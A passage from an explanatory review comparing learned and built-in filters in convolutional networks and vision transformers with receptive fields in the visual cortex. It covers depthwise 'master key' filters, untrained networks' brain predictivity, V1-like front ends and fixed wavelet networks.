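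A network trained on still photographs cannot learn direction selectivity, since nothing in them moves. This limit comes more from the training data than from learned filters in general. In 1998, Hans van Hateren and Dan Ruderman showed that an algorithm related to sparse coding produces filters for moving bars and edges when applied to short films of nature. Weight sharing prevents a network from learning another property of V1, the change from fine filters at the centre of gaze to coarse ones in the periphery.

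V1 cells also do more than first-layer filters. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used networks to predict how macaque V1 cells respond to natural images. The fifth convolutional layer of a network called VGG-19 gave better predictions than the network's other layers or a model built from Gabor filters. The first layer did worse partly because its filters are only 3 by 3 pixels, but the result also suggests that many V1 cells respond to more complicated patterns than a few parallel stripes.

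### Repeating patterns in the deeper layers

Displaying the weights of AlexNet's deeper layers reveals little. Each unit there receives input from many channels, which are the maps of responses that the previous layer's filters produce. Its weights compare neighbouring positions and combine channels at the same time. A depthwise-separable convolution does this in two steps:

$$Y_c=K_c*X_c,\qquad Z_d=\sum_c W_{dc}\,Y_c.$$

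In the depthwise step, the network convolves each channel $X_c$ with its own filter $K_c$. In the pointwise step, it uses the weights $W_{dc}$ to combine the results at each position into new channels $Z_d$. With 96 channels and 7 by 7 filters, an ordinary convolution needs $7^2\times 96^2=451{,}584$ weights, while the two steps together need $7^2\times 96+96^2=13{,}920$. Engineers adopted the method to save computation, but it also makes the spatial filters visible at every depth.

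*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) sorted more than a million trained 7 by 7 depthwise filters. The researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to compress each filter into a single number between 0 and 1. Similar filters get similar numbers. When the researchers displayed the reconstructions in order of their numbers, ten patterns stood out.

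Two of these patterns have a centre and an opposing surround, like Kuffler's retinal cells. The standard formula for them is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped blob minus a wider one. Other patterns are derivatives of this shape. A first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it detects edges. A second derivative has a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign. The remaining patterns are small crosses. Their origin is unknown, but they roughly match two elongated blobs at right angles.

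Babaiee and colleagues classified 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network; 81% in HorNet Tiny, which is built differently; and 57% in a third network, ConvMixer. They counted a filter as classified if its cosine dissimilarity from the nearest reconstruction was below 0.3, equivalent to a correlation above 0.7. At that limit, the reconstruction accounts for only about half the variation in the filter's weights ($0.7^2=0.49$), so the percentages include some loose matches.

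The mixture of patterns changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, centre-surround filters dominate the early layers, while crosses become more common later and make up nearly all the classified filters in the last layer. *Neural Echos* (2024) compares depthwise filters with receptive fields in the retina, which match the centre-surround patterns more closely than those in V1 do. But in an animal's visual pathway, centre-surround cells come before the first edge detectors, while these networks start with a layer of Gabor-like filters and then use centre-surround filters repeatedly.

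### Filters that work in other networks

If all layers use the same few patterns, filters from one network should work in another. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that depthwise filters tend towards general-purpose sets regardless of data, task or architecture. Many researchers had concluded instead that deeper filters become specialised, based on a 2014 experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues. Yosinski's team trained a network on the man-made objects in ImageNet, froze its early layers and trained the rest on natural objects. They found that accuracy fell more as they froze more layers.

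Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, but transferred only the depthwise filters. With all of these filters transferred and frozen, the network correctly identified 86.9% of natural objects, the same as a network trained only on natural objects. Shuffling the filters randomly between layers reduced this to 86.2%. Using only the filters from the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9% again.

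But depthwise filters contain few of a network's weights. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise filters with 49 weights each, or about 325,000 weights, just over 1% of its 28 million. Most of what the network learns is in the pointwise weights, which transferred badly. In a small ConvNeXt trained on photographs of food, freezing the network's own pointwise weights and retraining everything else on the same photographs reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 63.6%. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects how closely the layers had adjusted to one another, rather than how specialised they were.

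ResNet-50 is a better comparison with the 2014 experiment because its ordinary convolutions do both jobs at once. It kept 92.5% of its accuracy when Babaiee and colleagues transferred all 49 of its convolutional layers. Smaller ResNets kept much less. The layers of the more accurate networks transferred better, so deep layers do not have to specialise for a network to learn to recognise objects.

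Depthwise filters also transferred between quite different collections of images. A small ConvNeXt trained from random weights on 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs named the breed correctly in 36.3% of new photographs. When the researchers froze the filters it had learned and trained the other weights again, its accuracy rose to 52.4%. With frozen filters from a network trained on food, accuracy was 61.9%, and with filters from one trained on sketches, it was 63.9%. Filters from a network trained on only 2,040 photographs of flowers gave 45.2%.

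Larger collections generally produced more useful filters, whatever their subject. But filters learned from the sketches did better than those learned from the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, which gave 56.0%, so size alone does not explain how useful the filters are. Even filters from a HorNet trained on food gave 55.5%, although both the architecture and the subject were different.

### Eight filters in place of thousands

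Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of filters that could replace a network's depthwise filters while preserving its accuracy. They took 50 evenly spaced reconstructions from an autoencoder as candidates and replaced every depthwise filter $f$ in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest match of the form $af'+b$, where $f'$ is a candidate and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. They then repeatedly removed the candidate whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about ten were left. After a second search among close variants of those ten, they chose eight.

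The table shows ImageNet accuracy in two experiments. In the first, the researchers replaced the filters of a trained network and left its other weights unchanged. In the second, they trained a network with the eight filters frozen.

| Network | Learned depthwise filters | Original accuracy | Filters replaced, no retraining | Trained with eight frozen filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
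| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | – |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

Replacing the filters with eight random ones reduced accuracy to 1% or less. The replacement experiment is therefore good evidence that the learned filters resemble the eight found in the search, including in HorNet, which was not used in that search.

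The results with frozen filters are harder to interpret, because a network can adapt its other weights to the filters it is given. Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper reported in 2023 that many convolutional networks reach high accuracy even when their spatial filters keep their random starting values, because the network can learn to combine random filters into useful ones. Good accuracy with the eight filters frozen therefore shows that they are sufficient, but not that a network needs them.

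The eight filters helped most when there were few training images. The next table gives the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt on four collections.

| Collection | Training images | All weights learned | Frozen filters from ImageNet | Eight frozen filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
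| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The gain was 30 percentage points with cats and dogs, but on CIFAR-10 the eight filters did slightly worse than learning everything. The simulated retinal waves described earlier also helped more when images were scarce. The eight filters came from networks that had learned from over a million photographs, so they did depend on experience. But they give the network that receives them a head start, as inherited filters would give an animal.

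### A formula for the eight

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, described the filters with two operations, blurring and taking differences between neighbouring pixels. The blur is a version of the Gaussian made for a grid of pixels:

$$T(m,n)=e^{-(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)}\,I_m(\sigma_x^2)\,I_n(\sigma_y^2).$$

Here $m$ and $n$ count pixels from the centre, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the width of the blur in each direction, and $I_m$ and $I_n$ are standard mathematical functions called modified Bessel functions. The eight filters are then

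$$h_{1\text{–}4}=D^{\pm}T,\qquad h_{5,6}=D\,T,\qquad h_7=\delta-\gamma\,\nabla^2T,\qquad h_8=T.$$

Each of the four $D^{\pm}$ filters is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour on one side. $D$ is half the difference between opposite neighbours, taken horizontally or vertically. In the seventh filter, $\delta$ is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, and $\nabla^2$ adds up the four neighbours and subtracts four times the centre. Subtracting $\gamma\nabla^2T$ therefore sharpens the image. The eighth filter is the blur.

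Suppose a row of the blur is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Half the difference between each pixel's right and left neighbours is then 0.125, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.125, which is a smooth edge detector. The fitted blurs are very narrow, with widths of about half to three quarters of a pixel for most filters and about one pixel for the fifth and sixth.

When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the filters in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with their formulas, accuracy fell to 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the eight filters themselves. The small irregularities of the learned filters evidently affect the accuracy of a network that has adapted to them. The difference nearly disappeared after training with frozen filters, when accuracy averaged 82.5% with the formulas, 82.7% with the eight filters and 82.8% for the original network. But a previously trained network had determined which of the eight filters went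 where, and the other weights started from pretraining on the same photographs.

The fitted formulas show that the network's filters differ greatly from those in V1. Of the 6,624 filters, 4,176, or 63%, are blurs, and only 23% are edge detectors, all of them horizontal or vertical. In principle, these are enough to detect edges in any direction, because the derivative in direction $\varphi$ is a mixture of the horizontal and vertical derivatives, $\cos\varphi\,\partial_x+\sin\varphi\,\partial_y$. In these networks, however, the filters act on different channels, so Lindeberg and colleagues expect such mixtures only in the population as a whole.

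The edge detectors are also much less selective for orientation than V1 cells. When a grating is turned by an angle $\theta$ from the best orientation, the response of a round Gaussian's first derivative is proportional to $\cos\theta$, so it halves only at 60 degrees. In mice with four weeks of vision, the responses of most clearly tuned V1 cells halve at less than 30 degrees.

### Can a network discover locality?

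Engineers chose the small size of all these filters. A vision transformer can relate patches at any distance, but it still learns something about their layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in a trained model, patches close together had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. The embeddings were random at the start, so the model had learned the two-dimensional grid from the images.

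They also measured the distance between patches that exchanged information. The attention distance of patch $i$ is $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,d_{ij}$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $d_{ij}$ the distance in pixels. If 70% of a patch's attention weight is on itself and 30% is on neighbours 16 pixels away, its attention distance is 4.8 pixels. In the lowest layers, some of the parallel attention operations, called heads, were highly local, while others already covered most of the image. The average distance grew with depth, as receptive field size does in a convolutional network.

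Vision transformers need a lot of data to learn to attend locally. Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported in 2021 that large vision transformers had local attention heads in their early layers after training on 300 million photographs, but not after training on ImageNet alone. The models without local heads were less accurate. Convolutional networks have this locality before any training.

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, tested whether a fully connected network could learn locality if its training favoured having few connections. The method, called β-LASSO, repeats two steps:

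$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla L+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow 0\ \text{ if }\ |\theta|<\beta\lambda.$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the first step, the weight changes to reduce the error and shrinks slightly towards zero. In the second, any weight that is small enough is set to exactly zero. A connection remains only if it keeps reducing the error. The method contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

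The table shows accuracy after 4,000 passes through the training images. All four networks have three layers and differ only in the first layer or the training method.

| First layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Locally connected | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |

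β-LASSO closed most of the gap. The first layer began with about 118 million weights and kept fewer than the 9 million or so that a locally connected layer has. The surviving connections of each unit formed a small cluster in the image. Within the cluster they were spread out instead of filling every pixel, presumably because adjacent pixels are so alike that using both adds little.

The network did not learn weight sharing, and Neyshabur did not try to make it do so. The locally connected results show that the lack of weight sharing lowers accuracy only slightly on these small images. In deeper networks, the convolutional version was more accurate by almost four points on CIFAR-10, and Pogodin and colleagues found a gap of almost 17 points on ImageNet.

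Discovering locality also took a lot of training. On CIFAR-10, the network made 4,000 passes through 50,000 images, for a total of 200 million presentations. The training images included shifted, rotated and otherwise altered copies, and making those copies requires knowing where each pixel belongs. The data therefore supplied some of the knowledge that Neyshabur left out of the architecture. An earlier fully connected network trained without such copies reached only 58.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

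Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt showed in 2022 that locality can emerge without a penalty on connections, if the data have the right statistics. They trained small fully connected networks on artificial inputs of the form

$$x_i=\frac{\mathrm{erf}(g\,z_i)}{Z(g)}.$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise in which nearby pixels have similar values, and its statistics are the same at every position. The function $\mathrm{erf}$ squashes the values to between −1 and 1, and $Z(g)$ keeps the overall variation constant. When the gain $g$ is low, the input stays close to smooth Gaussian noise, but a high gain pushes nearly every pixel to one extreme or the other, which creates flat regions with sharp borders. The network had to distinguish two kinds of input that differed in how far apart pixels could be and still tend to have similar values.

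When the inputs had sharp borders, many units came to rely on one small region each, and together they covered the whole input. Their weights resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task, so similar filters had developed at different positions without any mechanism forcing them to match. When Ingrosso and Goldt used Gaussian inputs with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, the weights spread across the whole input as waves. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the input, pairwise correlations decompose naturally into waves, which have no particular location. Borders do have locations, and they depend on relations among many pixels at once, which pairwise correlations don't capture.

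The same mechanism could operate on photographs, which also have sharp borders and similar statistics in different places. But these inputs were far simpler, and a formula could generate as many as the training needed. Because the cortex already has local connections, the more relevant result for it is that similar input made the units' filters alike, as Blake Richards suggested could happen in the brain.

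### What similar filters reveal

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, looked for convergence beyond the early filters. They broke the activity of many networks into more than 200,000 independent dimensions and tested how well other networks' activity predicted each one. They then tested how well fMRI recordings from eight people looking at 872 photographs predicted the same dimensions. This second test reverses brain predictivity, which measures how well a network's activity predicts the brain's.

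Most dimensions were specific to one network and bore little resemblance to the brain. The brain recordings best predicted the few dimensions that nearly all networks shared. This held for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for 19 architectures (including vision transformers), and for networks trained on nine tasks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its resemblance to the brain. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these were much less brain-like.

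Such varied networks probably converge because of regularities in the images rather than details of their design. But all 19 architectures also learned the same task, classifying ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people chose and framed, usually with an object near the middle. A different objective can lead to different early filters even on photographs, as the colour filters of the AlexNets trained by clustering show.

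Dark-reared ferrets develop edge detectors without seeing images, while AlexNet had to learn its edge detectors from images. This convergence is good evidence that edge detectors are useful for describing natural images, but not evidence of how an animal acquires them, because evolution, retinal waves and visual experience could all produce similar filters.

Properties that would differ between these sources are more informative. Colour is one candidate, because retinal waves contain nothing that corresponds to the colours of objects. In 2004, Yoichi Sugita reported on monkeys raised for nearly a year under light of a single wavelength at a time. They could learn to match colours, but they judged similarities between colours differently from normal monkeys and had great difficulty recognising a colour when the lighting changed. So having cones from birth was not enough for normal colour vision.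 Sugita tested the monkeys' behaviour, so the deficit could lie in later visual areas, and the colour filters in V1 could be intact.

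## Experiments with networks given visual structure in advance

Trained networks usually end up with edge detectors, but inspecting them cannot show how much starting with edge detectors would have helped. To test this, engineers can build some structure into one network, leave it out of a similar one, and compare the two, either before any training or after equal amounts of training.

### Brain predictivity without training

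Brain predictivity depends on a linear readout, which researchers fit separately for each neuron or voxel $v$:

$$\hat y_v(x)=b_v+\sum_k w_{vk}\,\phi_k(x),$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ is the activity of the network's $k$-th unit for photograph $x$, and $b_v$ and $w_{vk}$ are numbers chosen to match the recordings. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to photographs left out of the fitting. The network's own weights never change, so a network with random weights can have a score too.

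Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner scored untrained networks in this way in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks, widening the last layer of each to give it orders of magnitude more random features. The brain data came from single neurons in two areas of macaque cortex (V4 and inferior temporal cortex) and from fMRI scans of people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, widening helped all three kinds of network a little, but the convolutional ones improved far more and ended with much higher scores.

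The researchers compared untrained convolutional networks with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The best untrained networks scored close to the trained AlexNet in human early visual cortex and about 70% as high in the higher ventral areas. Some of them rivalled it in monkey inferior temporal cortex.

Kazemian and colleagues then altered the convolutional networks to test which parts mattered. When they removed the rectification, the step that sets negative responses to zero, scores fell sharply and widening no longer helped. This is expected, because without rectification the network computes only weighted sums of pixels, and a linear readout of those sums is another weighted sum. They also shuffled the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a continuous patch. The number of weights stayed about the same, but the scores fell again, so the original scores depended partly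 on locality.

Although the best untrained network matched the brain well, a linear classifier trained on its features was far worse at naming scenes than one trained on AlexNet's features. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary in the same journal, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude that structure alone can help explain why models resemble brains. "Help explain" is suitably cautious, because the "untrained" networks in these experiments include a readout that has learned a good deal.

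### What the readout learns

Suppose a neuron responds to a vertical edge in a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. A linear readout can build an edge detector from a network's random filters, even though none of them looks like a vertical edge. A filter of this size has only 49 weights, and 49 random filters are almost certain to be linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them reproduces any 7 by 7 filter exactly. With rectified units this takes more filters, which is one reason very wide random networks score well.

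In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network architectures with fMRI responses in human inferior temporal cortex to 62 pictures of objects. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation than untrained ones. Reweighting the features to fit the brain data improved the match by 124%, so fitting made more difference than training.

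All three kinds of network had a readout, so the readout cannot explain why the convolutional networks beat the other two. The result of Kazemian and colleagues is therefore fairly secure as a comparison of architectures. It is much weaker evidence about what an animal has before it sees, because the readout was fitted to brain recordings from people with decades of visual experience, and a newborn's brain has no such recordings to learn from.

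### Early areas, late areas and a matter of averages

Other studies also find that random networks match early visual areas better than late ones. *Brain hierarchy score* compares trained and untrained versions of 29 networks, and predicts network units from fMRI responses rather than the reverse. Units in the untrained networks are harder to predict, particularly for higher layers and higher visual areas. In VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, training on ImageNet raises the correlation with macaque V1 neurons by only about 0.01, compared with about 0.13 for neurons in inferior temporal cortex.

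Human judgements of similarity also depend on learned features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that trained networks predicted these judgements with an accuracy of 0.438, compared with 0.333 for guessing. Untrained networks reached 0.352, so their improvement over guessing was less than a fifth as large.

By contrast, an early paper, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020), found that AlexNet with random weights matched inferior temporal cortex better than the trained AlexNet. It used representational similarity analysis, as did the study of two-month-olds. This method correlates a similarity table from the network with one from the brain, without a fitted readout.

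Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, had also found that an untrained network matched brain responses better than a trained one, this time in V1, and traced the advantage to each voxel's average response level, which had been left in the data. When these averages aren't removed, the patterns for any two photographs look alike mainly because they share them, and the degree of similarity depends mostly on how strongly each photograph drives V1 overall. Overall response strength also dominated the untrained network's similarity table more than the trained network's. The untrained network's table therefore resembled V1's, although the network was no better than the trained one at predicting which photographs produced strong responses.

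The next table shows the average difference at V1 in eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. A positive number means the untrained network scored higher.

| Method of comparison | Untrained minus trained |
|---|---|
| Similarity tables, voxel averages left in | +0.116 |
| Similarity tables, responses normalised within each scanning session | −0.012 |
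| Similarity tables, averages left in but overall strength factored out | −0.009 |
| Fitted readout | −0.054 |

With the fitted readout, the trained network did better in all eight people. Adding a constant to a voxel's responses cannot affect this method, because the readout has its own constant $b_v$. Leutenegger did not reanalyse Truzzi and Cusack's recordings, so their result may have a different cause.

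A control in the same experiment makes V1 scores hard to interpret for any network. Leutenegger divided each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and recorded only the brightness and local contrast in each square, giving 32 numbers. A readout of these numbers predicted V1's fMRI signal with a correlation of 0.417. The trained network, with 512 features on the same grid, reached 0.395, and the untrained one reached 0.342. Since a model can predict the signal fairly well without edge detectors, a high score is poor evidence that a network has V1's filters. The readout tests used one small network trained on tiny photographs, so they do not show how the much wider networks of Kazemian and colleagues would compare with the 32 numbers.

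### Better random weights and fewer updates

An untrained network can start with weights other than the usual random ones. In work first released in 2020, Franziska Geiger, Martin Schrimpf, Tiago Marques and James DiCarlo looked for a starting point from which a network could become brain-like with little training. Their measure combined how well a network matched four areas of monkey visual cortex with how well it matched behaviour, and they expressed each score as a share of the fully trained network's score.

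When training was stopped after 2% of the usual weight updates, the network had already reached 80% of the full score. Predictions of the higher areas improved most, while those of the early areas barely changed. When the researchers drew the initial weights from better-chosen distributions, the network had 54% of the full score before any training. They could also leave about 95% of the weights at their starting values and still get nearly 80%. All three methods together brought the network to about 80% with roughly a hundredth of the usual updates.

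However, Geiger and colleagues derived the distributions for the better starting weights from the weights of a fully trained network, so the "newborn" network started with a summary of what another network had learned from more than a million labelled photographs. Shuvaev and colleagues similarly compressed a trained network into a small genome. Both studies show that a short description can provide much of the benefit of training. In an animal, evolution would have to find such a description without a trained brain to copy.

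*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an artificial version of such a search. The researchers evolved convolutional architectures over many generations, selecting those whose responses best matched the brain's. With random weights, the selected architectures matched the brain better than pretrained classification networks did, whether the match was measured with a fitted readout or with similarity tables. An architecture can evidently hold more information about the visual system than most engineers build into it. But this search selected directly for similarity to brain recordings, whereas natural selection could favour an architecture only for what it let the animal do.

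### Face detectors from random wiring

Random weights can even produce units that respond much more to pictures of faces than to pictures of other things. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Seungdae Baek and colleagues found such units in the later layers of a randomly initialised convolutional network. A simple classifier could use these units to detect faces, although the network itself was untrained.

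Each of the tens of thousands of units combines local features of the image haphazardly, and none contains a plan of a face. Because faces have similar arrangements of light and dark parts, some of these combinations happen to match faces. This could explain how macaques only five and a half weeks old have face-selective neurons without an inherited template or much learning.

Baek and colleagues also found units selective for various other kinds of object, so random wiring does not favour faces in particular. It produces weak detectors for many categories, including some that no ancestor needed to recognise. Something else must explain why monkeys and people develop large patches for faces. Experience could do this by strengthening the detectors an animal uses most, which would fit the absence of face patches in monkeys that had never seen a face. The network's selectivity also has no effect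 until someone trains a classifier to use it, whereas a newborn that turns its head towards a face-like drawing already has the connections from detector to movement.

### Gabor filters that never change

Edge detectors are easier to build into a network than face detectors because a formula can describe them. In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which puts a model of V1 at the front of an ordinary convolutional network. This front end is a bank of Gabor filters whose angles, sizes and stripe widths follow the distributions that physiologists have measured in monkeys. Some of its units behave like simple cells and others like complex cells. Training adjusts only the layers after the front end.

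Real neurons do not give the same response twice, so the front end also adds noise:

$$\tilde r=r+\sqrt r\,\varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is a unit's response and $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A response of 4 varies by about 2, or 50%, while a response of 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Strong responses are therefore relatively reliable.

The researchers tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, on photographs with common corruptions such as blur, fog and static, and on images altered by adversarial attacks. The adversarial images, the hardest set, contained changes too small for a person to notice but calculated to cause an error.

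| Network | Ordinary photographs | Common corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 with the V1 front end | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

Accuracy under attack tripled, accuracy under corruption hardly changed, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by four percentage points. The network was far easier to attack without the noise, so much of the protection depended on it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a noisy V1 is useful than that innate filters alone are.

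Benjamin Evans, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers tested fixed filters differently in work first released in 2021. They trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as line drawings and silhouettes of the same classes. Networks with fixed Gabor filters were about 20 to 35% more accurate on these pictures than networks that had learned all their filters. They also tolerated noise better. A network that learns its first layer can pick up fine textures that happen to identify the training photographs but are missing from drawings. Gabor filters of a suitable size remove these textures.

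Neither experiment aimed to reduce the number of training images. In networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, fixing the filters lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, because the networks could have learned filters that suited those images better. An animal has less reason to accept that loss, because its filters are in place early but can still change.

The filters also need not be exact Gabor patterns to help. Biraj Pandey, Marius Pachitariu, Bingni Brunton and Kameron Decker Harris showed in 2022 that random filters with the right overall statistics can be enough. In an ordinary random filter, each weight is independent of its neighbours. They instead drew all the weights of a filter together, so that the weights at positions $t$ and $t'$ had the covariance

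$$C(t,t')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|t-t'|^2}{2f^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{|t-m|^2+|t'-m|^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The first factor makes the filter smooth. Weights a distance $f$ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at twice that distance. The second factor makes the filter fade with distance from its centre $m$, at a rate set by $s$. Filters drawn this way have a few light and dark blobs side by side, and many of them roughly resemble the receptive fields of V1 cells. Networks with a fixed first layer of such filters learned to recognise handwritten characters from fewer examples than networks with ordinary random filters. Three settings (size, smoothness and position) replaced a separate description for every weight. Haphazard wiring of the kind Dario Ringach proposed could produce something similar in a real cortex.

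### Nine wavelets and no labels

Detecting edges is only the first step of recognition. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) gave a network fixed edge detectors in every layer and let it learn how to combine them. This work builds on *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* (Passi, Kazemian and Bonner, 2024), which argued that such filters do not need to be learned.

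The network has 11 layers, and every layer uses the same nine filters. Eight are Morlet wavelets, close relatives of the Gabor filter, each at a different angle. The ninth is a plain blur. Each layer applies all nine filters to every channel it receives, so the three colour channels of a photograph become 27. It then discards the phase of each wavelet response and keeps only the strength, as a complex cell does, and uses learned weights to mix the channels at each position. In the second layer, for example, 27 channels become 243 after filtering, and the mixing step reduces them to 64.

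Principal component analysis sets the mixing weights. For each image $n$, the researchers averaged every filtered channel over all positions to get a list of numbers $x_n$. From $N$ images they calculated the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac1N\sum_n(x_n-\bar x)(x_n-\bar x)^{\mathsf T}$$

and used its leading eigenvectors, the combinations of channels that vary most from image to image, as the mixing weights. Suppose two channels have a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum, scaled to unit length, has a variance of 1.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2, so keeping only the sum preserves 90% of the variation. Once a layer has its weights, the procedure moves on to the next. It uses no labels and sends no errors backwards through the network.

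The layer sizes imply about 12 million mixing weights. The method can set all of them from a few thousand photographs because it needs only the covariances. A brain could plausibly use a similar method. Erkki Oja showed in 1982 that a cell whose synapses strengthen with correlated activity, while their total strength stays limited, will find the first principal component of its input. Linsker's model of edge detectors relied on a similar rule.

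After learning from 10,000 photographs, the early layers responded to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and some kinds of object. To test whether people could make sense of these features, the researchers took the 48 photographs that activated a channel in the last layer most and the 48 that activated it least. Participants saw half of one set and chose which of two other groups it resembled. One group came from the rest of the same set and the other from the opposite set.

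| How the network got its mixing weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Principal components in every layer, 10,000 images | 87% |
| Random weights | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Labels, one million images | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%. The network with random mixing weights had the same nine wavelets as the others, so its 68% measures what fixed filters and architecture provide by themselves. Learning the mixing weights in every layer added 19 points. Learning them only in the last layer gave a lower score than random weights, so the features have to build up from layer to layer. The supervised network had both labels and a hundred times more photographs, and the comparison does not separate the two advantages. Participants may also have matched some groups by a shared colour or texture, without recognising any object.

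Passi and colleagues next compared the networks with fMRI responses in the human ventral stream. Conventional networks started from random mixing weights and learned from labelled images. Hybrid networks started from principal components and then learned from the same labelled images. With only 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, networks that used unsupervised learning alone predicted the fMRI responses much better than networks with random weights. The hybrids improved on this from the sixth layer onwards and clearly outperformed the conventional networks. With 10,000 photographs, the hybrids' advantage over the conventional networks disappeared.

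Each readout learned from about 9,000 photographs paired with brain responses, so a network trained on 1,000 images depended on a readout trained on about nine times as many. The networks can still be compared with one another because they all had the same kind of readout. But the result does not show that 1,000 images are enough to produce a representation like the brain's.

Tests of object recognition avoid this problem. On miniImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet photographs, the hybrid learned faster than the conventional network and became more accurate, even when the researchers counted the 10,000 unlabelled images as part of its training. They then froze up to five of the 11 layers before training with labels. Freezing layers that held principal components reduced accuracy only slightly, but freezing layers with random mixing weights reduced it a lot. Shuffling the learned mixing weights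 removed the head start, so it came from particular combinations of channels and not from the general size or spread of the weights.

The advantage persisted when the unsupervised step used exactly the same images as the supervised one, so the network got more out of each photograph by learning how the images varied before it learned their labels. In these tests the network learned 10 to 100 categories from 10 to 100 photographs of each, and starting from principal components helped most when there were few categories.

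With random mixing weights and conventional training, the wavelet network learned at about the same rate as a standard ResNet-50, which also has to learn its spatial filters. The fixed edge detectors in every layer therefore did little or nothing by themselves to reduce the number of labelled images needed. Most of the wavelet network's head start came from exposure to images. The eight frozen filters of Babaiee and colleagues, by contrast, greatly improved accuracy on 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs. The two results are hard to compare directly because the architectures and image collections differ, and the eight filters came from a trained network.

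That conclusion is compatible with empiricism if empiricism allows for substantial built-in structure. The network started with locality, weight sharing, nine good filters and a learning rule that worked layer by layer, but it still needed photographs to learn which combinations of edges to keep. Passi and colleagues predict that people who view images with unusual statistics will adapt to the images' most variable features within minutes or hours, without any task or feedback. Checking this prediction would directly test whether human vision learns in the same way.

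### Transformers that start out local

In 2021, Stéphane d'Ascoli, Hugo Touvron and colleagues gave a vision transformer a preference for neighbouring patches at the start and let training remove it. In their model, ConViT, the attention from patch $i$ to patch $j$ is a blend of two parts:

$$A_{ij}=(1-g)\,\operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)+g\,\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\big(-\alpha\,|\delta_{ij}-\Delta|^2\big),\qquad g=\frac1{1+e^{-\lambda}}.$$

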